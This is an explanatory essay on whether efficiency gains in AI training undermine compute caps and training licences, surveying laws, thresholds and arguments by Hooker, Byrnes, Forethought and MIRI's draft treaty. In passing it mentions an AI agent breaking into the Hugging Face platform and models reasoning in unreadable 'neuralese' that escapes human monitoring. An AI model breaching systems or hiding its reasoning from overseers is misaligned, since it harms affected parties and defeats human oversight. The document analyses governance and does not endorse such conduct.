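# Do efficiency gains undermine compute caps and licences for frontier AI training?

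## Compute caps, training licences and what counts as an efficiency gain

Governments could limit the most powerful AI models through compute caps or training licences. A compute cap is a legal ceiling on training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model. A training licence is official permission to train models above a stated size. Both restrict what goes into a model rather than what the finished model can do. Developers keep learning to get more capability from the same compute, so AI systems may continue to improve even when developers comply with either limit. Governments have had the same problem when limiting fishing boats, farmed acres or water pumps, because the people who stayed in business sometimes learned to get more from each.

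### How developers train a model, and how they count compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During training the model processes data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes how this work usually proceeds. Developers choose an architecture and prepare a dataset, then pre-train the model in a long run over broad data that gives it general knowledge. They then use less computing to improve the model through fine-tuning on data for particular tasks, reinforcement learning from human feedback (people's judgements of the model's answers steer further training), and practice in using tools. Once the model is in use, each reply takes a little more computing, called inference.

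Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total for a whole run, while chip speed is the number of FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip speed to how fast it goes. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in most American laws, would take 10,000 of these chips about a year, or 100,000 of them a little over five weeks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

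There is no agreed standard for what counts towards a model's training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and many downstream companies repeat it. That argument is much weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

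### Why regulators look at compute

Governments worry about what a model can do, but they cannot test it before it is trained. Belfield notes that officials often learn of a dangerous capability only after training, or even after release. A developer can, however, estimate training compute before the run starts. Heim and Koessler add other advantages. Compute roughly tracks capability through scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute rises. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. It also tracks cost, so rules tied to it fall on rich companies and spare university laboratories.

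The hardware and power that frontier AI needs also make it easier to regulate. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list, and expects regulators to deal with five to ten large developers. The site for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Belfield thinks possible by 2030, would be hard to hide because it would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people.

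Belfield lists "significant algorithmic improvements" among the developments that would weaken the case. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains loosen the link between compute and risk, but expect this to be gradual. Gradual loosening is tolerable for a rule that only selects models for inspection, because the regulator can move the threshold. A cap without inspections leaves the regulator with no other check on risk as the link loosens.

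### Four instruments

Public debate often confuses four different rules. A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, but it forbids nothing by itself. Heim and Koessler propose using it as a first filter, then basing the developer's further obligations on tests of the model's capabilities.

A **cap on a single run** forbids any training run above a stated size. The developer may still start any number of smaller runs, so much depends on what counts as one run. For example, it matters whether further training of last year's model adds to the original count or starts a new one. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, addressed this for its own threshold by treating a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a distinct model with its own duties.

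A **cap on a developer's total compute** closes that gap by counting everything, including experiments, but it is much harder to enforce. Answering users of a popular system can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it, so the regulator has to separate the two or limit both. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run.

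A **training licence** requires permission before the run begins. Belfield sketches how licensing might develop from present rules. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a written case that it is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some biological experiments. The government could make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. A licence need not come with any ceiling. The government may license every developer who meets a standard or only a small, fixed number of developers, and only the second system resembles issuing a limited number of fishing permits.

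### The law in December 2026

The laws in force use thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. The Act's requirements can therefore still apply to a model that efficiency gains keep below the threshold.

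In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States have since passed their own laws. California's took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law that the governor signed on July 6, 2026 use the same threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI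 Systems*. Illinois also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Federal testing remains voluntary, and the Trump administration's order on it gives no FLOP figure. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the administration considered requiring a licence to release frontier models, similar to drug approval. It went further in one case on June 12, 2026, when it used export control powers to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access. The export control order applied to a finished model and did not limit training.

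Neither the EU, the US federal government nor any US state has a compute cap or a training licence in force. Scholars in China published a draft AI law in March 2024 that would put extra duties on models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use, but this is also a threshold rather than a cap or licence, and it is only a proposal. The United States does license hardware, requiring companies to get federal approval to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May, none of which had yet shipped. Such controls restrict the total compute available to a country's developers but do not limit the size of any one training run.

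The closest thing to a training licence before Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and review procedures. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban is based on capabilities, not FLOP. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the auditors who inspect developers. It would also allow emergency orders to suspend development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act's threshold is 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning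 and reinforcement learning.

The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account when reviewing the threshold, but would only let it raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold either way. Better methods let smaller runs reach dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing brings more small companies above it, which is a reason to raise it. Under the bill, the regulator could act only on the second reason. The bill may still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described it in late November as undergoing a rewrite, chiefly so that stricter state laws would survive.

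Industry has asked for more than the law now requires. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes mandatory third-party testing of every model above a compute threshold, with government power to block deployment if the tests reveal unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and applies it only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Anthropic warns that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall over time.

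There is already some sign that efficiency gains are bringing frontier models below compute thresholds. CSIS, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On December 4 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, published by the Chinese news site IT之家. McCandlish added that, because of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the rules did not cover the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models. Anthropic is promoting a lower threshold, though it says the change would burden it more than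 most of its rivals.

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

An efficiency gain is any improvement in methods or data that gives the same capability for less training compute. To put a number on it, researchers pick a reference date and ask how much compute the methods of that date would have needed to match a newer model. The ratio is the efficiency multiplier, and it leads to a simple formula:

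effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

Suppose a law caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP, and three years later developers need only a third of the compute for the same result. The multiplier is 3. A developer at the cap still uses 10^26 FLOP, but its effective compute is 3 × 10^26, as if the cap had tripled. A developer can match the old frontier with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

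The formula also gives the share of progress that a cap can remove. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If methods also improved threefold a year, an illustrative figure, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Progress that once took a year would take about two years and three months. The cap would slow the growth of capability considerably but not stop it. This calculation assumes that methods would improve just as fast if nobody could train larger models.

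The multiplier can differ between tasks, and some improvements help more in larger runs, so a multiplier measured in small experiments misstates the gain at the frontier. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

Efficiency gains come from several sources. Better *architectures* use fewer operations on each piece of text, for example by sending it through only part of the network. Better *data* lets a model learn more from each operation. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut a web archive from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes before training on it. *Distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else has already used. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate category for distilled models, which legislators later dropped. CSIS suggests they did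 so because they saw that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that would fall outside the category.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that *post-training*, everything done to a model after pre-training, can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published on December 4. They show that models with similar pre-training results can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well the base model predicts text (0.904 and 0.902, where lower is better), but they score 127 and 149 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on pre-training would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Not all of o3's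 lead is an efficiency gain, however, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Under a cap that counts only pre-training, the whole lead would look like an efficiency gain, but under a cap that counts every operation, only the part that the extra compute doesn't explain would.

*Hardware use* belongs on the list with a reservation. Software that keeps chips busy gets more operations out of the same machines and money, but does not reduce the number of operations a model needs, so it affects a limit set in dollars but not a cap set in FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Pistillo and colleagues cite a finding that the FLOP a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run of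 the same size would fall below the bill's threshold as computing got cheaper.

### Two ways a limit can fail

Efficiency gains can undermine a limit in two ways. First, licence holders may use better methods to reach the capability that the cap was meant to prevent. Whether they do depends on how fast the efficiency multiplier grows when training compute cannot, and on whether the cap also restricts the experiments that produce better methods. Second, unlicensed developers may catch up. If developers need a licence only above 10^25 FLOP, an unlicensed company can match an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP once the multiplier reaches ten, which takes a little over two years at the illustrative rate of threefold a year. The company must first get the methods through publication, staff who change jobs, or distillation.

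The answers can differ. If only the licence holders advance, officials still know which few companies to inspect and can tighten the terms of their licences. If outsiders catch up, companies that never had to apply for a licence will have dangerous capabilities.

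## The case that efficiency gains undo a cap, and the case that a cap holds

Both sides accept that effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency gains, and that a cap limits only training compute. They disagree about how fast efficiency will improve once training runs stop growing. Sceptics of caps expect it to keep improving much as before. Defenders expect improvement to slow sharply, because many of the gains come from larger runs.

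### Why sceptics expect a fixed cap only to delay

The sceptics' argument has four steps.

1. A model's capability depends on effective compute, so the number of operations matters only together with how well the developer uses them.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods even when nobody may train a larger model, because ideas also come from published work, better data and small experiments.
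3. Effective compute under a fixed cap therefore keeps rising, and in time it reaches the level that the cap was supposed to prevent.
4. The methods spread, so that level later comes within reach of developers too small for a regulator to notice.

On this account a cap buys time, and simple arithmetic gives the amount. Suppose a dangerous capability needs G times as much effective compute as the cap allows today, and methods improve by a factor of m each year. The cap then lasts for

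years = ln G / ln m

If G is 1,000, the cap lasts a little over six years when efficiency triples each year, 17 years when it rises by 50% a year, and 26 years when it rises by 30%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how much the cap's duration depends on the yearly rate of efficiency gains.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds were likely to fail. She was writing about rules that select models for inspection, but most of her reasons also apply to a cap. In her view, a fixed number works when the thing it measures is stable. For example, doctors can use one birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes over time.

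The relation between compute and performance changes quickly. Hooker found that on a public leaderboard of models whose parameters anyone can download, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outscored Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Hooker credits cleaner data, better techniques after pre-training, and new architectures. She expects the next big gain in efficiency to need a different architecture, because today's networks use most of their extra size to learn rare patterns. A compute threshold chosen for the old architecture would then be a poor guide to a model's performance.

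Hooker adds that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could escape that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training mix. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, warns that a fixed number gives developers a reason to game the count. A cap would give them a stronger reason, because it would forbid larger training runs instead of only adding duties.

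The leaderboard is weaker evidence against a cap than it first appears, because it compares models by their number of parameters, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much training compute as a larger, older one. Hooker also notes that developers train many strong small models by distillation from a larger "teacher". If a cap stopped everyone from building better teachers, this source of improvement would eventually run out. The scores show that a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time, but not that small models would have improved as fast if nobody had trained large ones.

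Hooker's remedy suits inspections better than prohibitions. She proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to pick out the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures, including compute. A government that used this threshold as a cap would ban a share of each year's models however safe they were, so it needs another way to adjust the cap.

Hooker later extended her argument from regulators to the industry in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which again cites small models that beat much larger ones. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, noted that the paper came out as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware, and wrote that Hooker was either early or about to be "very publicly wrong". Events have supported part of her case. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, as IT之家 reported, that most of the company's 2026 Claude models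 fell below 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed threshold did stop covering much of the frontier. But the companies that made this progress also kept buying more chips, so their progress cannot show how fast methods would improve without additional chips.

A cap could also push developers towards kinds of progress that it does not count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper about rules that rely on the scale of pre-training, uses "pretraining frontier" for the ceiling that limited resources place on what pre-training alone can achieve. Developers who reach that ceiling look for progress elsewhere, so the paper recommends that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms. A cap on pre-training would create such a ceiling by law.

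### Byrnes's argument that a far cheaper kind of AI exists

Hooker expects many improvements to gradually make a threshold less effective, while the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a single discovery could make it irrelevant. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, is roughly one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that its design must be simple enough to fit in a small genome. People used this brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution prepared them for none of these. Byrnes concludes that a learning algorithm far more powerful than today's language models exists, and that somebody will probably find it.

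He guesses that training such a system to human level would take roughly one consumer gaming chip and a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If the comparison is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A single Nvidia A100 chip could do it in about two years, and a hundred of them could do it in a week. No cap now under discussion is nearly that low, and a regulator could not find every group that owns a hundred chips.

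Byrnes thinks compute limits would not stop the research either, because it would be done by people who experiment with very small models and publish the results openly, and he considers it hopeless to regulate them. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects researchers to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one, and that knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would help governments only slightly.

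Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm by noting that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, go unfound for a long time. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a discovery can take a long time, but not that this one is likely in any given decade. The estimate of one gaming chip rests on Byrnes's reading of what the brain computes, which he calls a guess.

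Byrnes does not think ordinary progress in language models is fast. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by about 30% a year since 2018, not counting the original switch to today's standard architecture. Better data and other changes add to that. At 30% a year alone, the cap in the example above would last 26 years. His pessimism about compute limits therefore depends almost entirely on the undiscovered algorithm.

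### Why defenders expect a cap to hold

The defenders' argument also runs in steps.

1. Most past gains came from methods that save more compute as training runs get larger. Part of the measured improvement in efficiency was therefore a result of growing compute.
2. To find new methods, researchers must run experiments, which take compute, and some methods show their worth only in large runs.
3. A cap therefore slows both factors in the formula, because training compute stops growing and the multiplier grows more slowly.
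4. The remaining progress is slow enough for governments to study the risks and adjust the rules.

The argument depends on scale-dependent improvements, methods whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, gives a hypothetical example. One method halves the compute needed for a given result in a run of any size. Another halves it at 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. An analyst who compares each year's largest models with an old method will see the second method's advantage grow every year, even if nobody has invented anything since. The analyst will then report steady progress in algorithms when the cause is growing compute.

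Forethought judges that most improvements in pre-training have been of this kind, relying on experiments that a later section examines. The largest was the move from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. Forethought applies this to proposals to cap the size of training runs. Supporters of a cap have feared that the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold every year, and some have concluded that governments must restrict research as well. If much of that fall depended on larger runs, a hard cap would work better than previously estimated, and governments would have less need to police research.

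A cap may also keep researchers from noticing improvements. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the Transformer. At the scale of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat the older architecture by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. In small runs its advantage is modest, and a well-tuned older method can conceal it. Researchers who cannot run large experiments therefore need better judgement or more luck to recognise a good idea.

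Forethought acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress, depend on scale. It thinks they probably do, since a small model succeeds too rarely for the training to have much to reinforce, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide to the future if each level of compute makes different methods available, so progress could be faster or slower than predicted. The effect of a cap at today's frontier also depends on how much researchers have yet to discover below that level of compute, which nobody knows.

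Research also needs compute for experiments. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base for its R1 model, cost about $6 million. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cites reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. He says AI companies own far more chips than their headline models need because they use the rest to develop ideas and train models that may fail. Epoch AI warns in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that slower growth in companies' total compute may make it harder to run the experiments that lead to new algorithms. A government limit on total compute would cause such a slowdown, while a cap on single runs would not reduce the chips available for experiments.

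### The "Plan A*" estimate of 15 to 30 years

Few people have estimated how long compute limits alone could hold back dangerous AI. One estimate comes from the debate about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the deal's main terms as joint control of the chip supply, audits of data centres and shared research. The deal holds back software but lets hardware grow. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so progress could be explosive if the deal broke down.

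A staff member of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had worked on the scenario for months and proposed the reverse in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. Under this variant, "Plan A*", governments would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute, which would also slow algorithmic progress. The staff member thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

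The comment gives no calculation, but by the formula above, a delay of 15 to 30 years in closing a thousandfold gap implies that efficiency rises by between 26% and 58% a year. Byrnes's 30% for the core learning algorithm falls within that range. The threefold yearly gain that many proposals assume is far above it and would close the gap in about six years. The estimate also depends on a strict limit on all chips, including those that researchers use for experiments, and on governments keeping that limit in place for decades. It is weak evidence about a cap that limits only the largest runs.

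A new kind of AI that needs little compute could still make the estimate wrong. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that architectural leaps that work with far less compute than frontier models have been rare, and that there would be more reason to worry if Plan A greatly increased efforts to find them. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubts that small laboratories will find such a leap, saying that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale or compute, but gives no source for the figure. Both replies rely on the record of language models, which Byrnes considers the wrong kind of system to judge from.

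The disagreement is partly about how much AI still needs to change. In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists landmarks in the development of current models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the Transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and asks how much of a new paradigm is still required. A system that departs only slightly from current models would probably still need large training runs, so a cap would still restrict it. Byrnes's argument requires a system that branches off from this line of development at a much earlier point.

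### What developers do with an efficiency gain

Developers rarely use efficiency gains to cut spending. In Amodei's example, a company could use a method that doubles efficiency to solve 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Because a more intelligent model is worth so much, he writes, companies put the whole gain into smarter models and usually spend more than before, limited only by their finances.

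A developer already limited by a cap can still turn efficiency gains into capability, but it cannot multiply those gains by spending more on a larger run. Suppose a company can afford a run of 10^27 FLOP and then doubles its efficiency. Without a cap, its effective compute rises to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or to 6 × 10^27 if the better return persuades investors to pay for a run three times as large. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, its effective compute rises from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 and stays there until the next efficiency improvement.

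Under a cap on single runs, however, the company can still spend the money on experiments, data, researchers and inference. The cap also makes a better method more valuable, because a rival can no longer match a doubling of efficiency by buying twice as many chips and has to find or copy a better method. Amodei's account therefore gives sceptics a reason to think that a cap on single runs would speed up the search for efficiency. A cap on each developer's total compute would weaken that effect, because the company could hire more researchers but not give them more chips.

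Critics of American limits on chip sales to China similarly argue that scarcity forced DeepSeek to become efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects this, arguing that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that leading American companies constantly improve performance within fixed budgets. Amodei agrees that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since the company was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals. Both support chip controls, and Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek. Their reasoning weakens the claim that limits backfire, but it also supports the sceptics' premise that efficiency improves with or without a limit. If DeepSeek had plenty of chips, as Amodei says, it is a poor test of a strict cap.

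Amodei describes another kind of progress that a cap would not stop at first. Developers sometimes find a new stage of training to scale up, as they did in 2024 with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Spending on that stage started so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A developer at its cap could make room for such a stage by cutting pre-training slightly. The easy gains would last until the stage took up a large share of the permitted compute.

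### The premises on which the two cases part

Sceptics and defenders of a cap disagree about how fast efficiency would improve at fixed compute. Sceptics tend to project the past rate forward, while defenders subtract the part that came from larger training runs. With a thousandfold gap, a cap would last about six years on the sceptics' estimate and several decades on the defenders'. Measurements can narrow this range, but they cannot settle Byrnes's claim, because past progress in language models is weak evidence about an algorithm that nobody has found.

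The case that a cap holds depends on the important discoveries coming from experiments that the cap would restrict. It weakens if enough of them come from small models, theory or better data. If useful experiments need only a hundredth as much compute as the largest run, a cap on single runs barely restricts them, while a limit on total compute forces developers to choose between experiments and training.

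Sceptics of caps expect unlicensed developers to copy better methods or build on models that others release. Hooker notes that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face are base models, which are best suited to further training. If methods give larger gains in larger training runs, unlicensed developers would catch up more slowly, because a small developer that copied a method would get only a modest gain. Small developers can get round this limit through distillation.

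Sceptics of compute caps treat the record of limits on fishing boats and farmed acres as a precedent. The precedent is good only if AI developers can make up for missing compute as easily as a skipper can buy a better engine or net. Defenders can answer that researchers need compute to find substitutes for it, whereas an engine maker does not need a fishing licence to build a better engine.

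## Proposals to tighten caps over time or to restrict research as well

Sceptics and defenders of compute caps mostly argue about a fixed cap. Governments could also lower the cap as training methods improve, restrict the research that improves them, or make a better method less profitable for the company that finds it. People who propose these measures usually accept the sceptics' main point, that a fixed cap would fail on its own.

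Lowering the cap is the most direct remedy. If efficiency improves by a factor of m each year, the regulator can hold effective compute constant by dividing the cap by m each year. At the threefold annual rate assumed in many proposals, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years, though it could fall more slowly if the cap itself slows the gains. Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls because more machines become large enough to break it. The regulator has to watch smaller companies, then universities, and eventually people with a good home computer.

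### A ban above 10^24 FLOP, with limits on research

The most detailed proposal for a low cap is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think it could take decades for researchers to learn how to make superintelligence safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards it until then. The rules in the draft depend on the size of the training run.

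| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Member states forbid it |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Member states forbid it |

The ban begins at a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A separate limit covers further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with publicly released weights (the trained parameters). Governments cannot recall the released models, but they can stop developers from improving them with large amounts of extra training.

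Inspectors enforce these limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP and two years for one of 10^24. A forbidden run on fewer chips would therefore be very slow.

The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it, whereas the draft lets the coalition's technical body do both. Any lasting reduction needs the approval of both the United States and China. In an emergency, the body's director-general can lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days without that approval.

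Scher and colleagues put the ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a buffer against better methods. If efficiency triples every year, the rate they use, developers have already used up that buffer. A run at the 10^24 FLOP threshold with the methods of December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025.

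The draft restricts research too, mainly because efficiency gains shrink the chip clusters that inspectors must track. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and governments would soon need to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

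Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the cap on a schedule might have no warning of the next jump. Like Byrnes, they worry that a different kind of AI could need far less compute than today's. They want to halt development before AI systems can automate much of AI research, because those systems could find efficiency gains fast enough to offset the hardware limits.

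The draft would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or that would help developers evade inspection, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Approved runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an official list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of forbidden research.

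Such a treaty would ban some scientific work and have governments track the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the United States already restricts publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, openness and shared control between countries would reduce the danger. They also argue that the present race is worse for freedom, because it could leave control of a superintelligence with between one and ten people. That comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who don't, the treaty imposes heavy restrictions now to prevent a distant danger.

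The enforcement plan is weakest against the discovery of a way to train human-level AI with little compute, which is also what a compute limit handles worst. Interviews can reach the staff of known laboratories, but Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from people who experiment with very small models, and the draft agreement leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight. His guess implies that training a human-level system would take roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner may keep outside a declared site, could finish that run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement depends on AI continuing to need a lot of compute, but think it would probably work if governments adopted it soon.

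### AI 2040: more compute and open research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reverses this approach. After a temporary halt around 2030, governments would let developers resume training with ever more compute but try to keep methods from improving. One reason is that governments can count and guard chips more easily than they can stop a good algorithm from spreading. Forethought, although critical of the plan, adds that progress through compute is probably safer because developers can run very large models that reason in readable text. Developers who depend on software progress may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read.

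In a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, governments slow the growth of compute through cap-and-trade, selling companies permits under a total ceiling that rises every year. At first they let production of chips and robots quadruple annually, though Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a limit of one doubling a year. By 2032 the American ceiling is the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, because by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

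Expensive permits give companies a reason to get more out of each chip, which works against the aim of slowing improvements in methods. The scenario relies on regulation and openness to counter that incentive. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a rule called total research transparency. Companies may train models only in special data centres, where American and Chinese monitors log the work. Anyone may read almost all of the code and documentation, watch a model's training and rent chips on the site to run experiments on the unfinished model. The weights and much of the training data stay secret. To prevent theft of the weights, the data centres send out only about one megabyte per second, and outsiders bid for a share of that capacity.

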